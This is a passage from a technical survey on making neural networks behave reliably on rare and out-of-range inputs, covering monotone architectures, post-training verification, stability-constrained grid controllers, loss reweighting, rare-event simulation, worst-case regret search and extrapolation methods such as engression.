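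Messori and colleagues conclude from 73 peer-reviewed papers that physics-based models generally still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. Only a few of those papers deal with records, and almost all tests on records used models that output a single forecast. The review also leaves out preprints, including the October 2026 studies of probabilistic models. According to Physics World, the group that ran the *Science Advances* tests is now testing probabilistic models in the same way.

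Much of the reported failure on local temperature records probably comes from averaging, selection and the choice of reference. The case for a real weakness is stronger for wind, where the AI models' advantage fades at longer lead times and for records broken by wider margins. The best evidence on events with no close counterpart anywhere in the training data is still the cyclone experiment, in which FourCastNet clearly failed to extrapolate. Probabilistic models avoid the averaging, but they learn from the same historical weather, and their success on local records doesn't show that they would extrapolate to such events.

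## What does building in monotonicity guarantee?

An engineer who knows that the order quantity should never rise as stock rises can choose an architecture in which no setting of the weights breaks this rule. The guarantee holds at every input, including those far outside the training data, where the training loss has no influence. But it covers only the direction in which the output changes, so a monotone network's orders can still be far too large or too small. Engineers can also penalize violations during training or check the network afterwards. Neither method restricts the architecture, but a penalty doesn't guarantee monotonicity, and a complete check can take a lot of computation.

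### Giving every path a known sign

Each path of active units in a ReLU network adds the product of its weights to the output's slope. If no weight is negative, no product can be negative, so the output never falls as an input rises, whichever units are active. The same holds for any activation function that never decreases, because it multiplies each path's product only by slopes of zero or more.

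Ordinary gradient descent would push some weights below zero. The usual remedy is to train an unrestricted number v and use |v| or v² as the weight (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*).

Most policies need the constraint for only some of their inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a recipe by Runje and Shankaranarayana for this case. First-layer weights are non-negative for inputs that should raise the output, non-positive for inputs that should lower it, and unconstrained for the rest. All later weights are non-negative. In an inventory network, every path from stock to the order then has one non-positive weight followed by non-negative ones, so the order can't rise with stock. The recipe rules out the unit 0.3·max(y − 320, 0) that caused the runaway order, because its first-layer weight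 on stock is positive.

### Why ReLU units alone are not enough

A network of ReLU units with non-negative weights after the first layer can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input grows. The ReLU function is convex and non-decreasing, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. Applying a non-decreasing convex function to a convex function also gives a convex function, so every layer's outputs are convex in the network's inputs. This restricts how the output can depend on every input, including those without a monotonicity constraint.

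The base-stock rule max(120 − y, 0) is convex, since its slope rises from −1 to 0. But if the delivery truck holds only 80 units, the shop orders 80 at any stock up to 40, one unit less for each extra unit of stock up to 120, and nothing above that. This rule isn't convex, because its slope falls from 0 to −1 before returning to 0, and a convex function's slope never falls.

Designers long avoided the problem by using sigmoid or tanh units, which curve both upward and downward. These units level off, so the network's output has upper and lower limits, as in the networks that predict river flow. Networks with these units also train poorly if the starting weights put many units on their flat parts, where gradients nearly vanish.

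Sartor and colleagues show that ReLU units are enough if some layers use a reflected version, r(z) = min(0, z). The ordinary ReLU is flat for negative z and the reflected one is flat for positive z. Together they can express the truck's limit:

q(y) = 80 + r(max(0, 120 − y) − 80).

At a stock of 20, the inner maximum is 100, r(20) is 0 and the order is 80. At a stock of 100, the inner maximum is 20, r(−60) is −60 and the order is 20.

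They prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points if the activations level off on alternating sides from layer to layer. In the proof, the hidden layers mark out a region for each point, containing exactly those points whose values are at least as high, and the last layer raises the output by one step in each region. If the values are 2, 5 and 9, the output starts at 2, gains 3 in the second point's region and gains 4 more in the third point's region. No step is negative, so the last layer needs no negative weights.

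The steps become exact only as the hidden weights grow without limit. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds suitable weights, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy between the points or beyond them.

To make training easier, Sartor and colleagues let weights take either sign and choose the activation to match. If W⁺ holds a layer's positive weights and W⁻ its negative ones, the layer computes

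W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where σ is the activation and b a list of constants. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays level, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns this into a rise. On a heart disease dataset, their network classified 94% of test cases correctly, compared with 89% for a network with sigmoid units and non-negative weights. On the fuel economy of cars, its mean squared error was 7.34, compared with 10.31.

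### Limiting the slope instead

A different construction leaves the signs of all weights free and limits how steep the network can be. Suppose the slope of a network g with respect to an input x always lies between −λ and λ. Then

f(x) = g(x) + λx

has a slope between 0 and 2λ, so it never falls. A function with such a limit on its slope is called Lipschitz, and the designer enforces the limit by restricting the size of each layer's weights. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, which reported the experiment with log x, uses this construction. Sartor and colleagues object that it relies on very specific activation functions.

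The construction also works for policies whose slope must stay within a known range. For example, an order's slope with respect to stock y must stay between −1 and 0. If g's slope with respect to y stays between −½ and ½, the network g − y/2 satisfies both limits everywhere. Non-negative weights alone enforce only one of them.

### Where training measures the penalty

The effect of a soft penalty, such as the one in the inventory study, depends on where training measures the slopes. Most methods measure them at the training examples, and Sartor and colleagues note that this enforces monotonicity only within the training distribution. In the runaway example, the faulty unit is inactive at every stock level up to 320, so a penalty measured at training states is zero and has zero gradient. At a stock of 400, the slope is +0.3, and the same penalty measured there would push it down.

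Training could instead measure the penalty at points drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range. With stock as the only input and a range of 0 to 1,000, 68% of these points would lie above 320. But with many inputs, uniform points rarely resemble real ones. If usual values fill 90% of the range of each of 37 inputs, only 0.9³⁷ ≈ 2% of uniform points have every input in its usual range. The penalty would then hardly act where the policy normally operates.

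A compromise is to draw a training example and a uniformly random point, then measure the slope somewhere on the line between them. This covers the area around the data and the space between the data and the extremes. Any finite set of points can still miss small regions where the slope is wrong.

The penalty in *DIM* pulls the network towards a straight line as well as towards monotonicity. The method fits a line to the network's predictions in each training batch, sorts the predictions, and penalises each step between neighbours that is smaller than the line's step. Suppose the predictions are 0, 8 and 10 at inputs 0, 1 and 2. The fitted line rises by 5 per unit, but the second step is only 2, so the penalty is (5 − 2)² = 9 before averaging, even though the predictions never fall. *DIM* reports better accuracy with modest penalties, but this could come from general smoothing as much as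 from correct slopes.

### Checking a network after training

An engineer can also train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* turned this into a search for the worst counterexample, which is a pair of inputs where one should have the higher output but has the lower one. For a ReLU unit a = max(0, z), where z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the search adds a variable s that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraints

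a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ Us, a ≤ z − L(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces a = z, and setting s = 0 forces a = 0. Once every s has a value, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the network is monotone throughout the range of inputs searched.

The difficulty is the number of combinations, since a hundred units give 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ settings. Solvers can exclude most of them without trying each one, but not always. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* explains why by showing, as an earlier study had, that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method can prove in reasonable time, for every network, that none exists.

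The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Given a formula of true-or-false variables, it constructs a network g(z) with values between 0 and 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, g is zero everywhere, and otherwise it is positive somewhere. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines

f(z, t) = max(0, g(z) − t).

If g is always zero, f is also always zero, so it never falls as t rises. If g(z) = 0.6 for some z, f falls from 0.6 at t = 0 to zero at t = 0.6. A fast, complete monotonicity checker could therefore solve any such puzzle. This result applies to the hardest cases, and many trained networks may be easier to check. An architecture that is monotone by construction doesn't need the check.

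*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) reduces the solver's work by letting it ignore the largest part of the model, a network that feeds a linear output layer. Two much simpler networks set lower and upper limits on each number passed to that layer, and the model clips any number outside them. The solver searches for two inputs that could violate monotonicity for some numbers within the limits. Training penalises the violations the solver finds. Further adjustments then continue until the solver proves that none remain or training runs out of steps.

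In monotonicity tests on nine tasks with one input each, all nine networks finished with zero violations. The proof covers every input in a range the designer declares, so it is much stronger than a penalty at sampled points, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that range.

The published conditions for monotonicity seem stricter than necessary. They allow the two inputs to be equal, and the solver can then choose the upper limit for one and the lower limit for the other. It finds a violation unless the limits coincide, in which case the large network would have no influence on the output. Francobaldi and colleagues warn that ignoring the large network can enforce more than the property requires. Their other applications, robustness and fairness, allow the output to change by a small amount, which leaves some room between the limits.

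### Stability proofs for power grids

In power grids, a constraint on the controller's slope can guarantee how the whole system behaves. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, trained a small network at each bus, or connection point, of a local grid. Each network receives the deviation v of the local voltage from its target and chooses a correction u(v). In their model, the deviations at all buses change by

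v_next = v − X u(v),

where the matrix X describes how strongly a correction at one bus moves the voltage at the others.

With one bus and u(v) = sv, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − Xs. If X = 1, the deviation shrinks only when s is between 0 and 2. At s = −0.3, the factor is 1.3 and the deviation grows, as stock did in the runaway example. At s = 2.5, the factor is −1.5, so the voltage overshoots its target by more each time. For many buses, Cui and colleagues prove stability if each controller gives no correction at zero deviation and has a slope between 0 and a limit k_i, where the limits satisfy a matrix version of the one-bus condition, diag(k) < 2X⁻¹.

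The architecture keeps the slope between 0 and k_i. Its ReLU units switch on one after another as the deviation grows, and the slope is the sum of the weights of the units that are on. The limits apply to this sum, so individual weights can still be negative.

In a simulation of a standard 33-bus grid, a neural controller without these constraints produced very large voltage oscillations. In the model, a slope with the wrong sign would drive small deviations steadily away from zero, while too steep a slope makes them alternate in sign. The oscillations suggest that the upper limit on slope mattered more than monotonicity here. The constrained controllers were stable, and their average cost was 0.36 with limits tuned to each bus and 0.38 with one common limit, compared with 0.44 for the best linear controller.

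The proof assumes that the grid follows a linear model and that the designer knows X. It guarantees only local stability, meaning that small enough deviations die out. It doesn't cover a large disturbance in a grid that the model describes badly.

Proofs for other systems make different assumptions. The proof in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) covers controllers that keep a power grid at its normal frequency, such as 60 Hz. It assumes that the controllers are strictly increasing and have no jumps, that the grid's lines have no resistance, that voltage magnitudes are constant, and that neighbouring buses settle at phase angles less than 90 degrees apart.

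*Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) covers groups of vehicles as well as grids. It assumes that every part of the system is passive, which roughly means it can't release more energy than it has taken in. In the paper's simulations, monotone controllers reduced the cost of recovering from a disturbance by at least 30% compared with optimised linear ones, while unstructured networks often became unstable.

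Later work relaxes the requirement that each controller be monotone by itself. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) proves that it is enough for all controllers in a grid to be monotone collectively. For several inputs and outputs, control engineers usually define this as

(u(v) − u(v′))·(v − v′) ≥ 0

for any two lists of voltages v and v′. With one input and one output, this is ordinary monotonicity. With two, the controllers u₁ = v₁ − 0.5v₂ and u₂ = v₂ − 0.5v₁ satisfy it even though u₁ falls when v₂ rises. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes a simple way to build such controllers, which is to train a convex network and use its gradient as the control signal. The 2025 voltage study evaluated its controllers on the microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, using operational data from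 the campus.

Much of the testing still takes place in simulation. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) trains a monotone network with 20 hidden units on random power disturbances in a 39-bus model of the New England grid. Stability can also be proved without monotonicity. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) derives a stability condition by bounding each activation function, then trains the controller subject to that condition.

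### What a monotone network can still get wrong

If a monotone policy correctly orders zero at one stock level, it also orders zero at every higher level. Mistakes can carry over in the same way. If a network wrongly orders 70 units at a stock of 320, it may also order 70 at every higher level. In a shop that sells 60 units per period, stock then grows by 10 units each period without end. This growth is much slower than in the runaway example, but monotonicity doesn't prevent it.

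The guarantee also applies only to pairs of states that have the same values for all the unconstrained inputs. In the inventory problem with a five-period delivery time, 36 of the 41 inputs describe demand, prices and costs. A correct order for one product therefore sets no limit on the order for a product with a different demand history. Even when those 36 inputs match, two states are comparable only if one has at least as much stock as the other in all five stock positions. For independent random stock values, the chance of this is 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16.

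When an output should rise with an input, monotonicity sets no upper limit on the output beyond the data. It also allows the output to level off too early, as in the river-flow networks. The staircase in the universality proof satisfies the constraint even though it stays flat beyond its last step.

A policy's steepness has to be constrained separately, as the voltage example showed. An inventory policy that orders 3 units less for each extra unit of stock is monotone, but it multiplies a small surplus by 1 − 3 = −2 in the next period, turning it into a shortage twice as large. Requiring the policy's slope to be between −1 and 0 prevents this.

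Theory also requires the order to respond most strongly to the most recently ordered stock. A designer can build this in by changing the inputs. Let x₀ be the stock on hand and x₁ and x₂ the next two deliveries, with x₂ the more recent order. Give the network the sums

s₀ = x₀ + x₁ + x₂, s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = x₂,

and make the order non-increasing in each sum. An extra unit of x₂ raises all three sums, one of x₁ raises two, and one of x₀ raises only s₀. The order therefore falls at least as much for newer stock as for older stock.

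A monotonicity constraint can also be false for the function being learned. Eight of the nine functions in Francobaldi and colleagues' test aren't monotone. One of them, x + 4 sin(0.8x), falls from about 6.2 at x = 2.4 to 1.7 at x = 5.5. A non-decreasing network has zero violations but the wrong shape for this function. Because its output can't fall between these two points, its error must be at least half the drop, about 2.2, at one of them.

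### The cost in accuracy

When the true relationship is monotone, building in monotonicity usually reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary test data. Tan compared a monotone recurrent network with two unconstrained networks on five artificial risk-scoring rules. The monotone network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, ranged from 0.0004 lower to 0.0023 higher than that of the better unconstrained network. But the monotone network took longer to train. In 23 of 25 runs it was still training at the limit of 100 passes through the data, while the unconstrained networks had stopped earlier.

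On real data, requiring monotonicity can make predictions less accurate. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measured this loss for gradient-boosted decision trees that predict loan defaults. The constraint typically reduced AUC by between 0% and 2.9%. On the two largest datasets, with at least 100,000 cases each, the loss was usually 0.1% to 0.2%, even with constraints on up to about 60% of the features. The loss was larger on small datasets with many constraints. The accuracy of the predicted probabilities sometimes fell much more, with the Brier score rising by over 10%. Results for neural networks may differ.

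A small loss of accuracy from a monotonicity constraint doesn't prove that the constraint is correct. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) argues that the loss depends largely on which features are left unconstrained and on how researchers split the data. A model that ignores a feature is still monotone in it, so the best monotone model can't do worse than the best model without that feature. Suppose removing a borrower's debt from a credit model lowers its AUC from 0.80 to 0.79. Forcing the score to rise with debt can then lower the AUC by at most 0.01, even if the true relationship runs the other way. The paper recommends comparing the loss from the constraint with the loss from removing the feature. It also points out that accuracy within the training distribution doesn't measure how well a model extrapolates, and extrapolation is a main reason to use such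 constraints.

A correct constraint can considerably improve the accuracy of flexible models. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* tests networks that learn a curve on each connection instead of a single weight. The monotone version puts the coefficients of each curve in increasing order and keeps the connection weights positive. On random polynomials with positive coefficients, its median squared error was 0.01 with four inputs and 0.05 with six. The unconstrained version overfitted badly, with errors of 105.12 and 16,063. Such extreme failures probably have more to do with this type of network than with ordinary ones.

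A monotone network may also need to be larger. The same paper proves that replacing unconstrained features with monotone ones that separate the same groups of data points takes at most twice as many features. Any smooth function is the sum of a rising part and a falling part, so the network can replace a feature with two rising ones, its rising part and the negative of its falling part. Features that are already monotone don't need to be split.

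## Which changes to data, inputs and losses help on rare inputs?

Designers can give rare inputs more weight in the loss, collect or simulate more of them, retrain a policy on its worst cases, or assume how a relationship continues beyond the data. Whether these changes help depends on why the network is wrong. For example, extra weight speeds up slow fitting but can't replace missing examples.

### Weighting by inverse density

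In the example with two input cells, the rare cell learned slowly because its gradient was multiplied by its probability, 0.001. If we multiply the loss on each example by 1/p, where p is the probability of its cell, that factor cancels. Both cells then have curvature 1, and gradient descent on the full dataset reduces their errors at the same speed.

Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, analyse weighting in networks whose weights affect many inputs at once. Their theory covers very wide ReLU networks with two layers of weights and inputs on a sphere. Example i can have the weight c_i = 1/(n p(x_i)), where n is the number of examples and p(x_i) is the density of training inputs at x_i. After k steps of size η, the errors at the training points are approximately

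(I − 2ηHC)^k y,

where y lists the correct outputs, C is the diagonal matrix of the weights c_i, and H measures how strongly a correction at one training point moves the output at another.

Without the weights, corrections from a dense region dominate because it contains so many points. The weights turn each sum over training points into an approximate integral over the sphere, in which equal areas count equally. How fast the network learns a pattern then depends on the pattern's frequency but not on the local density of the data. In theory, a single stopping time could suit both dense and sparse regions.

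The integral is accurate only for patterns that vary slowly compared with the spacing of the training points. Five training points are too few to capture a wave with ten peaks, however large their weights.

Yu and colleagues also change how heavily the loss weights errors of different frequencies. Giving high-frequency errors more weight should help the network fit sharp features, such as the corner of a base-stock rule, but it also makes the network learn rapidly varying noise sooner.

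Weighting helps less when each training step uses one randomly drawn example. A rare example then has a weight of 1,000, so training is stable only for step sizes below 0.002. At a step size of 0.001, the common cell's error takes about 693 steps to halve, and there is an even chance that the first rare example has been drawn by then. The rare and common cells are fitted at the same speed, but only because fitting the common cell has slowed down.

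Oversampling avoids this by drawing rare examples more often. If half of all draws come from the rare cell, no example needs a large weight and a step size of 1 is stable. Five steps then have about a 94% chance of fitting both cells. However, oversampling adds no information because it repeats the same few examples.

### Why weights fade and noise grows

Example weights in the loss can lose their effect in a network large enough to fit every training point exactly. Each example's gradient is multiplied by both its weight and its error, so when the error is zero, the gradient is zero whatever the weight.

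In the linear approximation for very wide networks, gradient descent changes the parameters only by adding multiples of the training examples' gradient vectors. If those vectors are independent, exactly one combination fits all the examples. Any positive weights on the examples therefore lead to the same final function, with the same errors between and beyond the training points. The weights still matter if training stops early, the network is too small to fit every example, or a penalty on large parameters prevents an exact fit.

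Stopping early has its own cost, because large weights magnify noise. Suppose 5 of 5,000 examples come from a rare region and have a weight of 1,000 each, while the others have a weight of 1. The effective sample size for a weighted average is

(Σw)²/Σw² ≈ 20.

Random errors in five outcomes dominate such an average, so it is about as noisy as an average of 20 equally weighted examples. In a network, those errors can disturb parameters that also affect common inputs.

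### Rare outcomes are a different problem

Research on imbalanced regression is mostly about rare outcomes, which can come from common inputs. Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, generated data whose outcomes clustered around 0 and 1. They kept the number of examples with outcomes near 1 fixed, added more with outcomes near 0, and trained a small ReLU network on each dataset. The table gives the average absolute error.

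| Examples near 0 for each one near 1 | All examples | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The overall error halved while the network almost stopped predicting the rare outcome. Kowatsch and colleagues attribute this to common outcomes making up more of the loss.

But part of the increase may be correct behaviour. The networks were trained to minimise absolute error, and the best prediction for that loss is the conditional median. If an input is compatible with both outcomes and 0 is more likely, the median is close to 0. The inputs probably did overlap, since a network that only had to name the cluster was still wrong 6% of the time when the clusters were equally common.

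Weighting examples by their outcome can shift the network's predictions away from the average. Suppose that, for some input, demand is 0 with probability 95% and 100 with probability 5%, so the conditional mean is 5. If we count each high-demand example 19 times, the network learns to predict 50. Weighting by the density of the input leaves the prediction at 5, because all examples with that input get the same weight. Weighting by outcome may still be worthwhile if missing a high demand is much worse than a false alarm, but the network will no longer predict the average.

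Kowatsch and colleagues also trained a network on real measurements of abalone, a sea snail. Its error increased almost linearly as the true value rose above 10. As with weather records, we would expect some of this increase even if the network perfectly predicted the average outcome for each input, because the test groups examples by their actual outcomes. They recommend first deciding which outcomes matter, then checking whether the data contain enough of them. This seems a better starting point than equalising all outcomes.

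### When the true function is steep

Ehebrecht, Scharle and Atzmueller (2026), in *ELADO*, measured how much oversampling helps on a problem with rare, extreme outputs. Their networks learn to solve the equation

−∇·(a∇u) = 1

on a square, with u = 0 along its edges. We can think of a as how well each point conducts heat, and of u as the temperature when every part of the square produces heat at the same rate. The network receives a map of a and predicts the map of u. Although a always lies between 0.01 and 1, u is sometimes extremely large.

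Ehebrecht and colleagues first trained a Fourier neural operator, a network designed for such maps, on 1,000 random examples. They simulated new maps and sorted them by how badly this network predicted them. They kept 100 maps from each of ten equally wide error ranges, so easy and hard cases were equally common. They built a test set the same way. The table is calculated from the ratios they report, with the first network's error on ordinary maps set to 1.

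| Training data | Error on ordinary maps | Error on balanced maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Balanced | 1.23 | 1.24 |

Oversampling reduced the error on the balanced set by 30% but increased it on ordinary maps by 23%. The network became about equally accurate on both, mostly by getting worse at the easy cases.

Ehebrecht and colleagues investigated why the hard cases stayed hard by changing the inputs slightly and solving the equation again with a conventional solver. They divided the relative change in the output by the relative change in the input. This ratio, the local amplification factor, was higher for the maps with large prediction errors. The true solution is therefore very sensitive to small input changes for those maps, and they conclude that reweighting alone would probably not be enough.

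Suppose a thin band with conductivity 0.01 surrounds a region with conductivity 1. Nearly all the heat has to cross the band, so doubling the band's conductivity to 0.02 almost halves the temperature inside. If the band covers a tenth of the square, the doubling changes the input map by only about 0.3%. A network that blurs such small differences will be badly wrong about the temperature, even if it has trained on many similar maps.

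The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and both datasets had only 1,000 examples, so a much larger balanced set might reduce the error more. Putting the input on a logarithmic scale, which the oversampling experiment doesn't test, might also help. On that scale, the step from 0.01 to 0.02 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 1, so the network would no longer have to detect a tiny difference.

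### Steering simulations towards rare events

A simulator can supply missing examples, but most random runs contain nothing rare. Suppose 1 driving simulation in 10,000 contains a certain hazard, and only those runs produce a gradient that improves the response to it. If the hazard has probability p and the gradient is averaged over n runs, the noise in that average is about 1/√(pn) times its expected size. With 1,000 runs, the noise is about three times the expected gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the expected gradient takes a million runs. Self-driving car researchers call this the curse of rarity.

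Importance sampling, which helped testers find rare failures, also reduces noise in training. If half the simulated runs contain the hazard and each of those counts as 1/5,000 of a run, the ratio of noise to signal falls to about 1/√n when the hazards are alike, so a hundred runs are enough instead of a million. But this weighting leaves the expected gradient as small as before, so the policy still fits slowly. Removing the weighting makes the policy learn faster, but it then trains as if half of all journeys were dangerous and may brake too readily where ordinary and dangerous situations look alike.

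Importance sampling also requires knowing which situations lead to the event. In a chaotic system such as the weather, nobody can list the starting conditions that will produce a record heatwave a month later. Splitting algorithms search for them during the simulation by copying promising runs and stopping others. Suppose an event requires passing four stages, and one run in ten passes each stage. In the simplest version, we start 400 runs, keep the roughly 40 that pass the first stage, make ten copies of each, and repeat. The event's probability is the product of the four pass rates, 1 in 10,000. Without splitting, 400 runs would have only a 4% chance of producing the event even once.

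The difficulty is deciding which runs are promising. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) use an AI weather model to decide. They run 400 simulations in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, from 2 July towards a possible heatwave in early August. At regular intervals, the AI model forecasts how hot the target week will be in each simulation. The algorithm then copies the simulations with the hottest forecasts, stops some of the others, and reweights the simulations so that the estimated probabilities stay correct.

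Lancelin and colleagues checked the results against 50,000 ordinary simulations. The 400 steered runs gave accurate probabilities for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, including those expected only once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for heatwaves expected about once in 50 years or more often. An older splitting method, which copied the simulations that were hottest at the time, failed for heatwaves rarer than about once in 100 years because current temperature is a poor predictor of a heatwave weeks later.

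The AI model was trained on 100 simulated years, and by itself it gave wrong probabilities even for events expected once in a few decades. Its errors matter much less when it is only used to choose which simulations to copy. PlaSim still simulates every heatwave, and the weights correct for the copying, so a poor forecast mainly wastes computation. Steering the simulations this way reduced the computation needed to produce examples of once-in-10,000-year heatwaves by a factor of more than 100. The gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller for France, where it peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

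The simulated heatwaves can only be as realistic as PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues didn't test how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones. They suggest training AI weather models on such heatwaves but haven't done so. An inventory designer could similarly copy the simulated runs in which stock grows fastest, which might reveal a runaway order long before random testing would.

### Training on the worst cases

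Another approach is to search for conditions in which a trained policy does badly. The lowest reward is a poor target for the search, because it tends to find conditions in which no policy could do well, such as a complete network outage. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search for regret instead. For a scenario e, they define it as

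R(e) = J(π_e*; e) − J(π; e),

where J is the total reward, π is the trained policy and π_e* is the best reference policy for that scenario. In practice they use the best of several established rules as the reference. Their system, ReGuard, trains a second network to choose the changing conditions, such as bandwidth and packet loss, that make this gap as large as possible.

In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, a conventional rule called BBR kept sending data near full capacity. Sage, a learned controller, slowed down too much after each loss and had 94% lower throughput.

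Training Sage on such scenarios didn't reliably protect it in its worst cases and often made it worse in others. Hè and colleagues tried this with adapted versions of two earlier methods: Genet, which generates increasingly difficult scenarios, and Mowgli, which continues training on recorded data. Retraining increased the gap under normal conditions by up to 24% for Pensieve (which chooses video quality), up to 81% for Park (which assigns jobs to servers) and up to a factor of 15 for Sage. Since a network uses the same weights for many inputs, an update that makes it send more after a packet loss can also change its behaviour under normal conditions.

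ReGuard therefore leaves the controller unchanged and adds rules that occasionally correct its actions. Hè and colleagues compare the controller with the successful reference policy in each bad scenario, and label the states in which it acted too aggressively or too cautiously. A program searches for simple conditions that identify those states, with thresholds taken from normal operation. When the conditions hold, the rules raise or lower Sage's sending rate by a fixed step.

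| Controller | Gap under normal conditions | Gap in discovered scenarios | Share removed by the first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (logarithmic scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% |

The rules also reduced the normal gap by 19% to 36%. Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures of the protected controllers and relearned the rules from all the evidence. After three rounds, the gap they could find for Sage was 3.8%. The rules also worked on scenarios from other search methods, removing at least 90% of Sage's gap on two sets. This suggests that the rules correct general weaknesses rather than memorised cases.

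Park's weakness was easy to understand. In the discovered scenarios, it sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% normally, even though at least one fast server was idle for 98% of Park's decisions. One rule detects small jobs that arrive when the slow server is busy and a fast one has room, and other rules then make fast servers available.

A rule with a single threshold is also useful outside the training range, because it applies however far the input exceeds the threshold. A rule that blocks all orders when stock is more than twice the target would stop the runaway order at any stock level above that. It would also block a sensible order if the target were badly out of date.

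Hè and colleagues prove that the regret of the scenario they find is at least

max R − ε − δ,

where ε is how far the search falls short of its best possible result and δ bounds how far the reference falls short of the best policy. Neither number is normally known. A large gap therefore proves that a serious weakness exists, but a small one may only mean that the search was poor or that the reference policies share the weakness. The method also needs good reference policies, which decades of network engineering have provided but which a newer field may lack.

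### Assuming how the function continues

Weighting can't extend a network beyond its training data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, note that the weights needed to correct for a change in the input distribution tend to infinity as the training density approaches zero. Where that density is zero, there are no examples to weight, so a method has to assume how the function continues.

Engression assumes that noise enters before the function is applied:

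Y = g(X + η),

where X is the input, η is random noise and g is strictly monotone. Suppose an ice cream shop records the temperature forecast and its sales, and sales depend on the actual temperature. The forecast never exceeds 30 °C, but it can be wrong by up to 3 °C. Sales on the days with the highest forecasts therefore contain information about temperatures up to 33 °C.

We can extract that information step by step. If forecast errors have a median of zero, median sales at a forecast of 28 °C equal g(28). If the 75th percentile of sales at a forecast of 27 °C also equals g(28), then the 75th percentile of the forecast error is 1 °C. The 75th percentile of sales at a forecast of 30 °C must then be g(31), even though no forecast ever reached 31 °C.

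To use all percentiles at once, Shen and Meinshausen train a network f(X, ε) that receives a random number ε as well as the input and outputs one possible outcome. The training loss is the average of

|Y − f(X, ε)| − ½|f(X, ε) − f(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent. The first term pulls the outputs towards the observed outcomes, and the second keeps them spread out. The minimum is at the correct distribution of outcomes. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers g as far beyond the training range as the noise reaches. Larger noise therefore allows further extrapolation. The result is exact for the median but not for the conditional mean, since average sales at a forecast of 31 °C also depend on sales at up to 34 °C.

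If the noise is added after the function, as in Y = g(X) + η, outcomes at the edge of the data give no information about g beyond that edge. Shen and Meinshausen analyse this case for a quadratic function with two training inputs. As the number of observations at those inputs grows, engression approaches the straight line through the correct values there. For x + x² and training inputs 1 and 2, this line is 4x − 2. It gives 10 at x = 3, where the correct value is 12, and 38 at x = 10, where the correct value is 110.

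They also tested engression on 590 prediction problems from real datasets, with all test inputs outside the training range. The table gives the share of problems on which each method's squared error was well above the best method's. The neural network results are averages over many training settings.

| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than twice the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 14% | 2% |
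| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Network trained on squared error | 60% | 21% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

Linear regression did much better than the ordinary network, so many of these relationships were probably close to linear beyond the training range. Part of engression's advantage may come from the fact that it tends to extrapolate almost linearly. Each problem had only one input.

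Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, make an assumption about extremes instead of the position of the noise. They transform the input and the outcome so that both follow the same standard distribution, in which a value's size reflects how rare it is. They then assume that the median of the transformed outcome Y* approaches

a x* + b (x*)^β

as the transformed input x* grows, where a lies between −1 and 1 and β is at least 0 and below 1. The straight-line term dominates far from the centre unless a is zero. Buriticá and Engelke show that this holds for a broad class of models, including many in which the noise enters after the function.

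In the simplest case, a = 1 and b = 0, an input so high that only 1 in 10,000 exceeds it leads to a median outcome that is equally rare. To turn this rarity back into a number, the method fits a curve to the tail of the outcomes. If 1 outcome in 100 exceeds u, the value that 1 in 10,000 exceeds is approximately

u + (σ/γ)(100^γ − 1),

where σ is the scale of the tail and γ measures how heavy it is. With u = 100 and σ = 20, the prediction is 251 for γ = 0.2 and 299 for γ = 0.3. A small error in the estimated tail can therefore change the prediction considerably, even if the assumed relationship is right.

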